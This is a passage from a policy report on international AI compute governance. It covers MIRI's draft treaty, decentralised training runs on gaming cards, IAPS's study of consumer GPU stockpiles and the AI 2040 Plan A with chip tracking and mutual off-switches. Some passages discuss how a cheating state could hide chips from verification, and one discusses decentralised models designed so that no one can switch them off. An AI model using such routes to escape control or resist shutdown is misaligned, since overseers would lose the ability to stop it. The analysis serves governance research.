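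The agreement would restrict research on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered machines. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the research that the technical body bans. Scher and colleagues write that such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but that without it ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring those is "certainly not morally desirable". They would rather monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can do this research. The ban would hit developers of decentralised AI hard, since it applies to their ideas as well as their hardware. The exemption for home computers also depends on the research ban. If the ban failed, the coalition would have to choose between accepting the danger and lowering the limit.

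One reader thought that limiting chips was the wrong approach, because superintelligence might need only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, which one H100 could perform in about a day and an RTX 5090 in under three. If this is right, no limit that lets people keep their gaming computers would help.

Another reason for governments to lower the limit is that finished models run on so few chips. The agreement lets people run existing models freely because Scher and colleagues judged, as of August 2025, that those models did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Barnett warned a year later that companies might soon build dangerous models. He notes that the parameters of the best open-weight models take up about 1,000 GB and fit in thirteen H100s, so an undeclared cluster of legal size can run them. If a company published a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have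 to monitor all such clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. Like Sastry and colleagues, he would rather control training.

### An adviser's objection and the replies

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* is an essay by someone who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips. The adviser accepts that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and supports some export controls and customer checks. But whoever ran a worldwide system of control over computing power would hold enormous power at a time when many democracies are weakening. They could use it to make their rule permanent, and the adviser thinks such a future could be worse than no future at all. The adviser thinks the controls would probably add more danger than they remove, whereas advocates of a halt tend to treat it as a small delay in exchange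 for a large gain in safety.

Supporters of chip controls often point to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. The adviser replies that uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the uranium and leave the people who use the electricity alone. AI chips are general-purpose, so an inspector checking for dangerous uses has to look at what the users are doing. Shavit had hoped for a technique that identifies only the dangerous uses and keeps the rest private. The adviser looked for one for many months and concluded that it probably does not exist.

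Under MIRI's agreement this objection applies mainly to people who use data centres, since nobody would inspect a small computer at home. But more home users join that group as they move their computing to the cloud, which Barnett recommends encouraging. He advises governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote remote access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. He describes the costs of his recommendations as relatively small. For a small firm, though, they would mean renting a machine at a site that inspectors might later visit instead of owning one that nobody else can look into.

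Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse because a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also propose safeguards, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared between countries. This is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts that and so sees the monitoring as a burden with no matching benefit. The United States and China would each hold a veto, which protects them from each other but does little for citizens whose own government misuses the system.

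On the technical question, MIRI's plan needs less than the adviser was looking for. As long as large-scale training depends on fast links between chips, inspectors could prevent it by installing slow cables, without reading anyone's data. Slow cables would not help against dangerous uses of a finished model, which Scher and colleagues agree are much harder to detect. The adviser's point therefore still holds for those uses, which are also what would force governments to monitor small clusters.

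Other researchers are more hopeful about private inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and found that states could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, using computations that keep the data private. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make such rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. At MIRI, Cankaya has drafted a privacy-preserving system that engineers could add to existing data centres, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and asks specialists to point out his mistakes. These proposals mainly aim to hide a government's or company's secrets from a rival state's inspectors. A design that does this would not necessarily protect individual customers from the operator or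 their own government.

A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, might also protect customers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks these environments could restrict how people use AI while keeping their data private, but is unsure whether they are secure enough. A commenter on the post objected to the whole approach, writing that companies have for decades used such sealed areas to enforce copy protection and defend their business models against the people who own the computers.

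## Decentralised AI and what personal computers can run and train

MIRI's draft treaty would leave home computers alone, while Howard expects any such system to reach them eventually. Which outcome is more plausible depends on how much AI work a home computer can do. Home hardware is already good at running trained models but very poor at training new ones.

### Running models on a gaming card

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, the RTX 5090, could run open-weight models as good as the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025. If the gap has stayed the same, a top gaming card in December 2026 can run models as good as the best ones from the first half of the year.

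The scores behind the estimate show how quickly small models improve. GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 1,275 in June 2023 on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 1,286 a year later. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on an index that combines several tests. A 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 53 less than eight months later. The best models also improved, and GPT-5 scored 69 the following week.

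In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 8 billion parameters that scored within a point of OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, on three of Epoch AI's measures. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 8 GB, so it fits on a typical laptop, which could generate up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models for particular tests, so the real gap may be longer. A Tencent model with only 4 billion parameters scored 61% on hard science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. On a broader test of academic knowledge, it scored 52% and Claude scored 77%.

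Small models improve quickly partly because they learn from large ones trained in data centres. DeepSeek made its laptop-sized model by training a small Alibaba model on answers from its own much larger one. If governments stopped the large training runs, people could keep the models they had, but the models that fit on their computers would improve more slowly.

The short gap matters most to people who worry about finished models. In the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The US government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, and Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public. The first open-weight models at that level will probably be too big for a gaming card, but if the pattern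 holds, smaller models at that level will follow.

### Training over the internet

Chips have to update each other several times a second during training, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) would take 5,000 years if the machines exchanged every update in full over a typical home connection.

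Developers get around this by exchanging less data. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for a while, then shares a compressed summary of what changed. This lowers the model's quality somewhat, and the reduction grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI estimates that a run across 10,000 machines might need six times as many FLOPs as one in a data centre to get the same result.

Large companies also spread training over several sites by linking their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from community projects on the internet. The companies' sites would still be large enough for governments to find, so the argument about home computers concerns only the community projects.

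Training a model takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter for each token, a small piece of text. INTELLECT-1, by the start-up Prime Intellect, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs. The table compares it and three later runs with a frontier run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, about the size of the largest in 2025.

| Model and developer | Parameters | FLOPs | Hardware | Share of a frontier run |
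|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | up to 14 servers at a time, each with 8 H100s | 0.01% |
| Consilience, Nous Research (2025) | 40 billion | about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | machines of approved participants | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI (2026) | 72 billion | about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 0.1% |
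| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about 60 outside machines at a time, mostly with gaming cards, plus Pluralis's own | 0.006% |

Alexander wrote that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that even this run used specialised AI chips, spread across different places. He did not name the run, but Covenant-72B fits the description. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs grow about fivefold a year, so all four shares are probably lower when measured against the largest runs of late 2026.

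*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that anyone with the hardware could help train through Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. An automated system tested the updates and chose which to use. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

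Covenant-72B was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67% and Llama 2 scored 66%. INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Consilience 24%, while guessing would score 25%. The best decentralised model was therefore nearly three years behind the companies' models, whereas an already trained model running on a gaming card is less than one year behind.

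The hardware was also far more powerful than a home computer. Eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia AI chip after the H100, have the speed of about 18 H100s, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have exceeded MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on its own. A register of data-centre chips would have listed all their chips.

### A run on gaming cards

Pluralis-8B comes closer to what Howard had in mind. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues report in *Agora* (2026) that the start-up Pluralis Research trained it over 40 days in May and June 2026 and shut out most data-centre chips. Of the 330 outside machines that took part, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090. Another 23% had expensive workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data-centre chip that Pluralis allowed because it closely resembles one of those cards.

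A model of this size does not fit on a gaming card while it trains, so Pluralis cut it into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine only one. The machines passed partial results forward through the stages and corrections back. Sending each batch uncompressed over the slowest connection Pluralis accepted would have taken more than three seconds, while a typical machine needed only about 0.3 seconds to process it. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that its stages could exchange a hundredth as much data. Machines holding the same stage averaged a twentieth of their parameters every 20 steps to keep their copies from diverging.

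This worked better than many people expected. Outside machines left the run more than 600 times, but it still produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as H100s in a data centre would have. Its training results were slightly worse than those of a comparison run in one cluster.

Few home computers could have joined, though. Pluralis required 80 GB of ordinary memory, which is more than most gaming computers have, and half the machines had more than 500 GB, which suggests they were servers. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own machines. By Pluralis's count, the whole network was about as fast as 40 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic.

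A frontier run would need 16,000 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B, which used about 100 machines at a time, including the company's own. At the same efficiency, that would take about 1.7 million machines for 40 days or 185,000 for a year. Epoch AI expects a sixfold loss of efficiency with many machines, which would raise the number needed for a year to more than a million. Alexander cites an estimate that a frontier run on ordinary phones and computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world. Requests to join Pluralis-8B came from only 612 internet addresses.

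Under MIRI's treaty the project would probably have been impossible. Its machines worked together on one job, so they would have formed a covered cluster well over the limit. The run also passed 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, so American and Chinese inspectors would have had to be present on site, but the machines were spread across multiple sites.

Reinforcement learning, another kind of training, suits scattered machines better. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. The machines that produce the attempts don't need to exchange data with each other while they work. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that only produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. Clark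 (2025), in *Import AI 409*, thought that success would increase the number of groups able to compete in advanced AI. But Prime Intellect started from a model that came from Alibaba, and it trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

### How fast decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, about twentyfold a year. If that continued while frontier runs grew fivefold a year, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will continue, because it depends on people supplying the machines, but thinks the problem of slow connections can be solved.

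Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects that drew on many people's computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins for medical research, could have done 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs in a hundred days at its peak, about as many as were used to train GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a larger training run than any frontier run of 2025. From these cases Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but would not catch up with the frontier this decade. Covenant-72B set a new record three months later, but it used less than twice as many FLOPs as Consilience, the largest run Epoch AI had counted.

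Decentralised networks are more likely to get extra computing power from idle AI chips than from home computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of those in operation. A register could list the chips that networks borrowed from the rest, so even one that left out every gaming card would cover most of the growth that Epoch AI thinks plausible.

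### Warehouses full of gaming cards

A government or company could also buy gaming cards and put them in a data centre, where slow internet connections don't matter. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, studied whether Chinese organisations might do this to get around US export rules. Its 2024 report, *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, combined a review of the technical literature, interviews with experts in distributed computing, and simulations of how many cards a determined buyer could collect by 2035. The simulations covered a cautious legal buyer, a buyer with a huge budget, and a buyer facing tighter US enforcement.

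IAPS concluded that the buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years, and that better enforcement would cut the number to about a third. At the time, a top gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and gave three to six times as much theoretical speed for the money. But IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. The buyer could quickly reproduce GPT-4 with the stockpile but would not keep up with the frontier. The stockpile would have at most a fifth of the AI computing power China was likely to make for itself.

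The United States now keeps the RTX 5090 out of China. Buyers elsewhere have put the card into AI servers in bulk, which supports IAPS's view that the practical obstacles are manageable. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 gave about six times as much speed per dollar as an H100 at $30,000, but at the prices sellers were asking in September 2026 it gave only 1.3 to 2 times as much.

IAPS advised the US government to keep distinguishing consumer cards from data-centre chips by how companies design and market them, because it knew of no technical definition that would stop chip designers from finding a way around it. This supports critics who doubt that a law can set a lasting limit based on speed. IAPS's measures would bind exporters and manufacturers and would not require anyone to register a home computer, but one of them could still affect home users. IAPS wants manufacturers to make gaming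 cards more clearly different from AI chips, and notes that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some. Hobbyists who run AI models would then get a worse card for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

### What the developers want

Most of these developers want to stop a few companies from controlling AI. "It's extremely important that it's not in the hands of one nation, one corporation," says Weisser of Prime Intellect in *I can do it with a distributed heart*, a January 2025 article in The Economist. The start-up Gensyn argues that training has become too expensive for all but the largest organisations, and that researchers would publish openly again if they didn't have to earn back the cost of their computers. The aims in Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* include guaranteed access to basic models and a shared say in how they are run.

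Covenant AI and Pluralis disagree about what to do with the finished model. Covenant AI published its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run Covenant-72B. Pluralis wants models that nobody can take a full copy of, so in its design no participant ever holds all the parameters. This lets the people who contributed computing power keep earning from the model together. Such a model would be collectively owned, but nobody could run it privately at home. Distributing the computing doesn't settle who is in charge, either. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over governance, according to *Templar's Exit*.

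Privacy is mainly a reason to run models at home. Whoever operates a chatbot can read the conversations. Alexander gives the example of a mass shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier over descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. Someone who runs a model on their own graphics card avoids this kind of review, though some people think cases like this one are a reason for more of it.

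AI risk advocates worry most about decentralised AI's aim of resisting shutdown. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) raises this worry from inside the community, as Long works at Pluralis. If many people train and run a model together and nobody holds all of it, no single participant can switch it off. But in 2026 Pluralis could have ended its own run at any time, because only its machines held the first and last stages. It also decided which machines could join, and each had to renew its permission regularly.

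Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, shares the community's distrust of concentrated power but still wants a way to slow AI down. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, he prefers to start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or build AI. If that proved too weak, governments could prepare a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people time to get ready. In one version, every industrial AI chip would contain a small security component and would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval each week. The approval would cover all chips or none, so the signers couldn't favour one company over another.

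Consumer hardware would not have the component. Buterin wanted to avoid spy chips and forced off-switches in people's laptops, and thought that a pause didn't need to be complete to be useful. The plan answers part of Howard's objection, since nobody would get a licence that others lacked. But it depends on home computers remaining a small part of total computing power. If Howard was right that gamers had more computing power than AI companies in 2023, a pause on industrial chips alone could not have cut the total by 90% that year. AI chips have multiplied since, and their combined power roughly tripled in 2025, so the plan has become more workable.

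### Whether home computers need tracking

For anyone mainly worried about large training runs, these figures are a good reason to leave home computers out of GPU tracking. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who looked into renting out an RTX 4070 for AI training found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity cost. A register of gaming cards would burden millions of people and give officials almost no information about who was building advanced AI.

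The opposite inference assumes that a fixed level of ability is dangerous. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for that ability by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match the frontier models of 2025 in a little over six years. If decentralised runs also grew twentyfold a year, it would take less than two years. With the algorithmic gains alone, a single RTX 5090 running for a year would reach that level after nine or ten years, if the model fit in its memory.

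Networks of gaming cards would therefore become a problem for regulators well before any individual computer did. Epoch AI similarly writes that decentralised projects limit the scale of models a government can regulate by watching large data centres. A government could accept the risk, restrict the research as MIRI proposes, or extend its rules to the cards.

Pressure to monitor home computers could come sooner from people running AI models than from people training them. Barnett worried about small clusters of H100s running a dangerous published model, but within a year, a smaller model of similar ability has tended to run on a single gaming card.

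## AI 2040: tracked AI chips and possible limits on consumer hardware

Most people who want to control AI chips promise to leave home computers alone, but say little about what governments should do if that stops being safe. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives a level of consumer hardware production that would be worrying and two measures governments might take if the world were heading there.

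The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a story about a race to superintelligence that ends badly. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but the announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

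The six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, think governments are unlikely to follow their advice. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimated a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

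### Where the AI chips would go

The two governments would not trust each other, so each would need to know where the other's AI chips are. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040* but is not a listed author, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Factories would sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors would check that they did. Officials would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2040* estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country could inspect.

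AI 2040 assumes that a cheating government would hide the remaining 1.5% of AI chips and train dangerous AI on them. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage. Of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, 1.5% is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 700,000 RTX 5090s. A deal that can survive this much hidden hardware could also survive thousands of hobbyists who each keep an old H100 at home, but Alexander mentions no exemption for them.

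His later essay on Astral Codex Ten lists the duties in more detail. The last column below is this report's interpretation of what each duty would mean for an individual.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Effect on someone at home |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the government and accept inspections | Factories that make AI chips | Somewhat dearer AI chips |
| Register and accept inspections | Buyers of AI chips | None for a gaming card; the full duty for a single H100 |
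| Get permission to resell | Owners of AI chips | Few or no second-hand server chips |
| Register, guard against hackers, publish the size of training runs, and prove what code is running | Data centres | More outsiders can check how companies train AI |
| Install chips that either the US or China can halt | Data centres | Online AI services could stop suddenly |
| Release no new open-weight models after 2030 | AI companies | Old models keep working, but no newer ones arrive |

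Under the halt mechanism described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada and need messages from the United States. If China found the United States cheating, it would stop sending messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same in return. Alexander adds that the cryptographic version may not be ready in time, in which case the two countries would have to use cruder off-switches.

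Plan A includes such a drastic safeguard because the plan would let computing power keep growing. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes a limit on growth of fourfold a year and a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, which is about 15 for every American. If the deal collapsed, both countries would have enormous numbers of chips to race with. MIRI's treaty would keep AI chips scarce, whereas Plan A would make them plentiful but put them where two governments could watch them and turn them off.

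Companies would keep training better AI in these data centres, within a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, the governments would stop raising the limit until researchers had found out how to make smarter AI safe.

### When phones and home computers would come in

Alexander says Plan A "primarily regulates AI chips", which are very different from the chips in consumer devices. An H100 costs $40,000, he writes, so a device that costs less does not contain one. That is true, but a cheaper chip may still do the same work. Alexander imagines combining "hundreds of smaller chips" to equal one H100, but fewer than two and a half RTX 5090s match its raw speed. His price test will also stop working as computing gets cheaper. He says the price of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, and at that rate an H100's worth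 would cost about $6,700 after five years and $1,100 after ten.

Alexander's main reassurance is Plan A's estimate that someone would have to link 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not in secret. As long as that holds, the United States can rely on the deal without knowing where people's laptops are. Plan A's concern here is a rival state, much more than hobbyists.

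The figure overstates the difficulty of secrecy because it counts every phone and old laptop. A government would pick the fastest machines, and somewhat more than a million with good gaming cards might be enough. IAPS thought a determined Chinese buyer could perhaps collect that many cards. Hiding such a stockpile would be difficult, but far easier than hiding the cooperation of hundreds of millions of phone owners.

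AI 2040 acknowledges that its estimate could fail if advanced AI set off an economic boom. Factories might then make so many phones and computers that one actor could buy the equivalent of 5–10% of today's total without attracting attention. The paper calls for governments to act if consumer production seemed to be heading for about twice its current level.

Ordinary growth would also reach that level. Alexander expects consumer computing power to double by the mid-2030s without any boom, which implies growth of about 8% a year. Nvidia's best gaming card gained about 11% a year between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. Plan A runs until 2040, so governments would face the question of consumer limits while the deal was still in force. Alexander also suggests that they might skip the consumer measures if no boom comes, which seems inconsistent with his own forecast.

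Governments would then have two options, which they could combine. The first is cap-and-trade, in which a government limits the total number of consumer chips companies may produce and issues permits that they can trade. The price of chips would rise until demand fell to the permitted level. The second is for manufacturers to redesign the chips so that nobody can use them to train AI. If governments combined the two, the cap would apply only to chips of the old design, and companies could make unlimited redesigned ones.

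The cost to a buyer would depend on details that Alexander does not give. If permits counted computing power, an RTX 5090 would need about 21 times as many as a typical laptop, so a permit price that added $10 to the laptop would add about $210 to the card. Strong demand can also make permits very expensive, and in Plan A's story a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032. Consumer permits should cost far less than that if redesigned chips are available, since most people would switch to them and only those who wanted a chip that can train AI would still pay for permits.

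Alexander expects the tax to last only briefly, until manufacturers have the new chips ready. However, governments might want to keep it for the revenue. In the plan's scenario, permits for computing power fund a citizens' dividend when only 8% of Americans still have jobs, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

A more basic weakness is that the trigger depends on hardware production and ignores algorithmic progress. Doubling consumer production would halve the share of the world's devices that a secret project needs. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, the rate MIRI uses, that share would fall from 5–10% to about 0.6–1.1% within two years, even with no growth in production. Waiting for production to double therefore makes sense only if governments also slow algorithmic progress.

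Alexander concedes in *Introducing Plan A* that the deal becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He writes that there are cheap ways to delay that day, but that preventing it altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A aims to finish the safety research before then, so it has a deadline, unlike MIRI's treaty.

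AI 2040 would slow algorithmic progress by requiring companies to publish their methods, which would take away most of the profit in finding better ones, and by having the two governments ban the most dangerous lines of research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and argued that only researchers with security clearance should see such work. An author replied that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were the political will. Open methods would help hobbyists in the short run, but they would also reach anyone hiding chips, and so home computers would become a concern sooner.

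### Controlled medicines and the costs Alexander admits

Alexander wrote his defence after several critics called Plan A Orwellian. He compares its chip rules to the American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that sell it register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that doctors in the state can read. A month's supply still costs only $14, and companies keep bringing out new versions of stimulants. Alexander thinks AI chips would be easier to regulate than Xanax because fewer, larger companies make them.

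He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by strictness of regulation and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. These are guesses. For regulation, Alexander's own guess was from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th.

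The comparison with drug rules supports Alexander on factories but works against him on individuals. Nobody can legally buy Xanax without a doctor's prescription, and the state keeps a record of each purchase. Critics fear that buying a computer will require the same kind of permission and record. Alexander himself calls the drug rules "extremely burdensome" for doctors and patients, who miss prescriptions and go through shortages. Plan A is milder, and Alexander is right on the narrow question of a laptop licence, because a person who buys a laptop would not have to register it or ask anyone's permission. At worst, they would pay more or get a chip that can't train AI.

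He also argues that people already live with much more surveillance than Plan A would add. Banks know what their customers buy, and in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed customer checks and other conditions on some chip exports with little protest. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts those rules and objects only to Plan A, but it did not persuade one reader, who called drug scheduling and financial surveillance two of the worst regulatory developments of the past fifty years.

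Alexander accepts that Plan A would reduce freedom by regulating the chip industry more heavily, temporarily taxing consumer hardware, and ending new open-weight models. He also worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts meant to spread it. He defends the timing by saying that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be clearer.

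### Home servers and locked chips

Some of the strongest objections in the comments on Alexander's essay came from people who run servers at home. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten had built a desktop in 2016 from cheap old server parts, which had worked well ever since. The commenter worried about having to register a powerful home machine or losing it, not about phones and laptops.

Alexander's answer about licences covers only phones and laptops, and this objection holds up against Plan A as he describes it. A data centre could not sell its retired H100s without permission, and a hobbyist who bought one would have to register and accept inspections. If nearly all AI chips must go to licensed data centres, the second-hand supply would disappear. These rules would be stricter for small owners than MIRI's allowance of 16 H100-equivalents.

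The commenter would accept rules that applied only to hardware too powerful to run at home, and suggested an ordinary 120-volt American outlet, which supplies at most about 1,800 watts, as the dividing line. An H100 needs roughly 1,250 watts with cooling and other equipment, so the limit would currently be one or two H100s. The computing power allowed would rise automatically as chips became more efficient, whereas officials would have to raise a fixed limit themselves. Regulators would dislike this because the rule would one day exempt a machine that can train a dangerous model.

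Another reader thought that this would not matter, because by the time a laptop could train something like today's best models, AI companies would have far better ones and would have used them to secure computer systems and prepare vaccines. The reader conceded that home hardware could become a concern if the companies' models hit a plateau while ordinary computers caught up. Plan A deliberately creates such a plateau. From the mid-2030s, the cap on AI ability would stay fixed while chips and algorithms kept improving, so the models that home computers could train would get closer to the leading ones every year that the pause lasted.

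The home-server owner also feared chips that restrict what their owners can do with them. The commenter already bought AMD cards because Nvidia had limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its cards. Alexander says only that manufacturers would modify the chips, and readers argued at length about whether that is possible.

The sceptics pointed out that a chip unable to do the arithmetic behind AI couldn't draw graphics or do much else either. Defenders replied that AI chips combine large circuits dedicated to multiplying big grids of numbers with a lot of fast memory right beside them, and that few other jobs need this combination. A chip without it could still train a model in theory, but too slowly to be worthwhile. One sceptic answered that this applies to current hardware, while the consumer measures are for a future in which ordinary chips are good enough to train AI models.

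Another dispute was over where to draw the line. A defender noted that American food inspectors object to apple butter with an average of four rodent hairs per 100 grams but allow three, so the law routinely includes arbitrary limits. A critic replied that buyers pay more for faster chips but not for more rodent hair, so manufacturers would design products that fall just short of the limit, and officials would respond by widening the definition until it covered nearly everything.

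The sceptics have the better evidence on today's gaming cards. Pluralis has already trained a model mainly on such cards, and even IAPS, which favours chip controls, offered no technical definition. Slower links between chips, a common suggestion for data centres, would do little to stop a training run that already uses the internet to connect its chips. A manufacturer could make the card much worse at multiplying grids of numbers, but that would also make it worse at running AI models and games that use AI to draw the picture. Or it could add software that tries to recognise and block training, which would justify the commenter's fear of locked chips.

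Some people thought a few hobbyists' preferences should not count for much against the risk of human extinction. The home-server owner replied that most of Plan A seemed good, and asked only for a wide gap between the machines that need control and the ones people can own. Another reader reported that an online forum had about 250 posts on whether Plan A would end home-built gaming PCs, and about one saying that it would not affect consumer graphics cards. That point is correct until production approaches the trigger.

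### What a home computer could still run

Plan A would affect home users sooner through the models they can download. After 2030 the United States and China would stop letting companies release new open-weight models. Nobody would search people's computers for older models, and owners could keep running any they had saved on their graphics cards.

Alexander describes the plan as banning the training of new open-weight models of any kind. The plan's text, as hardlyworking1 quotes it in *Executive summary*, recommends against releasing the weights of frontier models. The difference matters to home users because the models that fit on one gaming card are never the largest. If governments banned only frontier releases, companies could keep publishing small models, although the best small models are trained using large ones.

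AI 2040 gives two reasons for restricting published models. A secret project could use a strong one to speed up its own research, and in its scenario only two months separate AI at the level of top experts from superintelligence. Anyone can also strip the safeguards out of a model they have downloaded, and terrorists might then use it to design a biological weapon. Both arguments are about capable models, so neither gives much reason to ban a small one that performs far below the frontier.

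Alexander suggests that people may lose little from the ban, because open-weight models might disappear by 2030 anyway. A strong one costs more than $100 million to train in 2026, and few companies would spend $10 billion on one and then give it away. Readers gave reasons why some would. Nvidia sells more chips if many firms can run their own models, and a Chinese company that cheaply copied an American model's abilities could ruin its rival's business by giving the copy away. Businesses that don't want to hand their data to an AI company also want models they can run themselves.

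In exchange, companies would have to publish their algorithms, so that any company with enough chips could build comparable AI. AI 2040 predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. This would spread power among companies and governments. It wouldn't help a person with one graphics card, who could read the published algorithms but couldn't afford the training run.

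Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thought it misleading to present such a plan as close to mandatory open source. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that users want open software mainly to check it for hidden behaviour, and that training code and data are much easier to check than model weights. A commenter with experience of testing models preferred to have the weights, because more of today's techniques work on them. A co-author of the response then admitted that most of the training data would be in a closed database that outsiders could not fully examine. People also want open models for private use, which published code doesn't make possible.

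### Who could read people's conversations with AI

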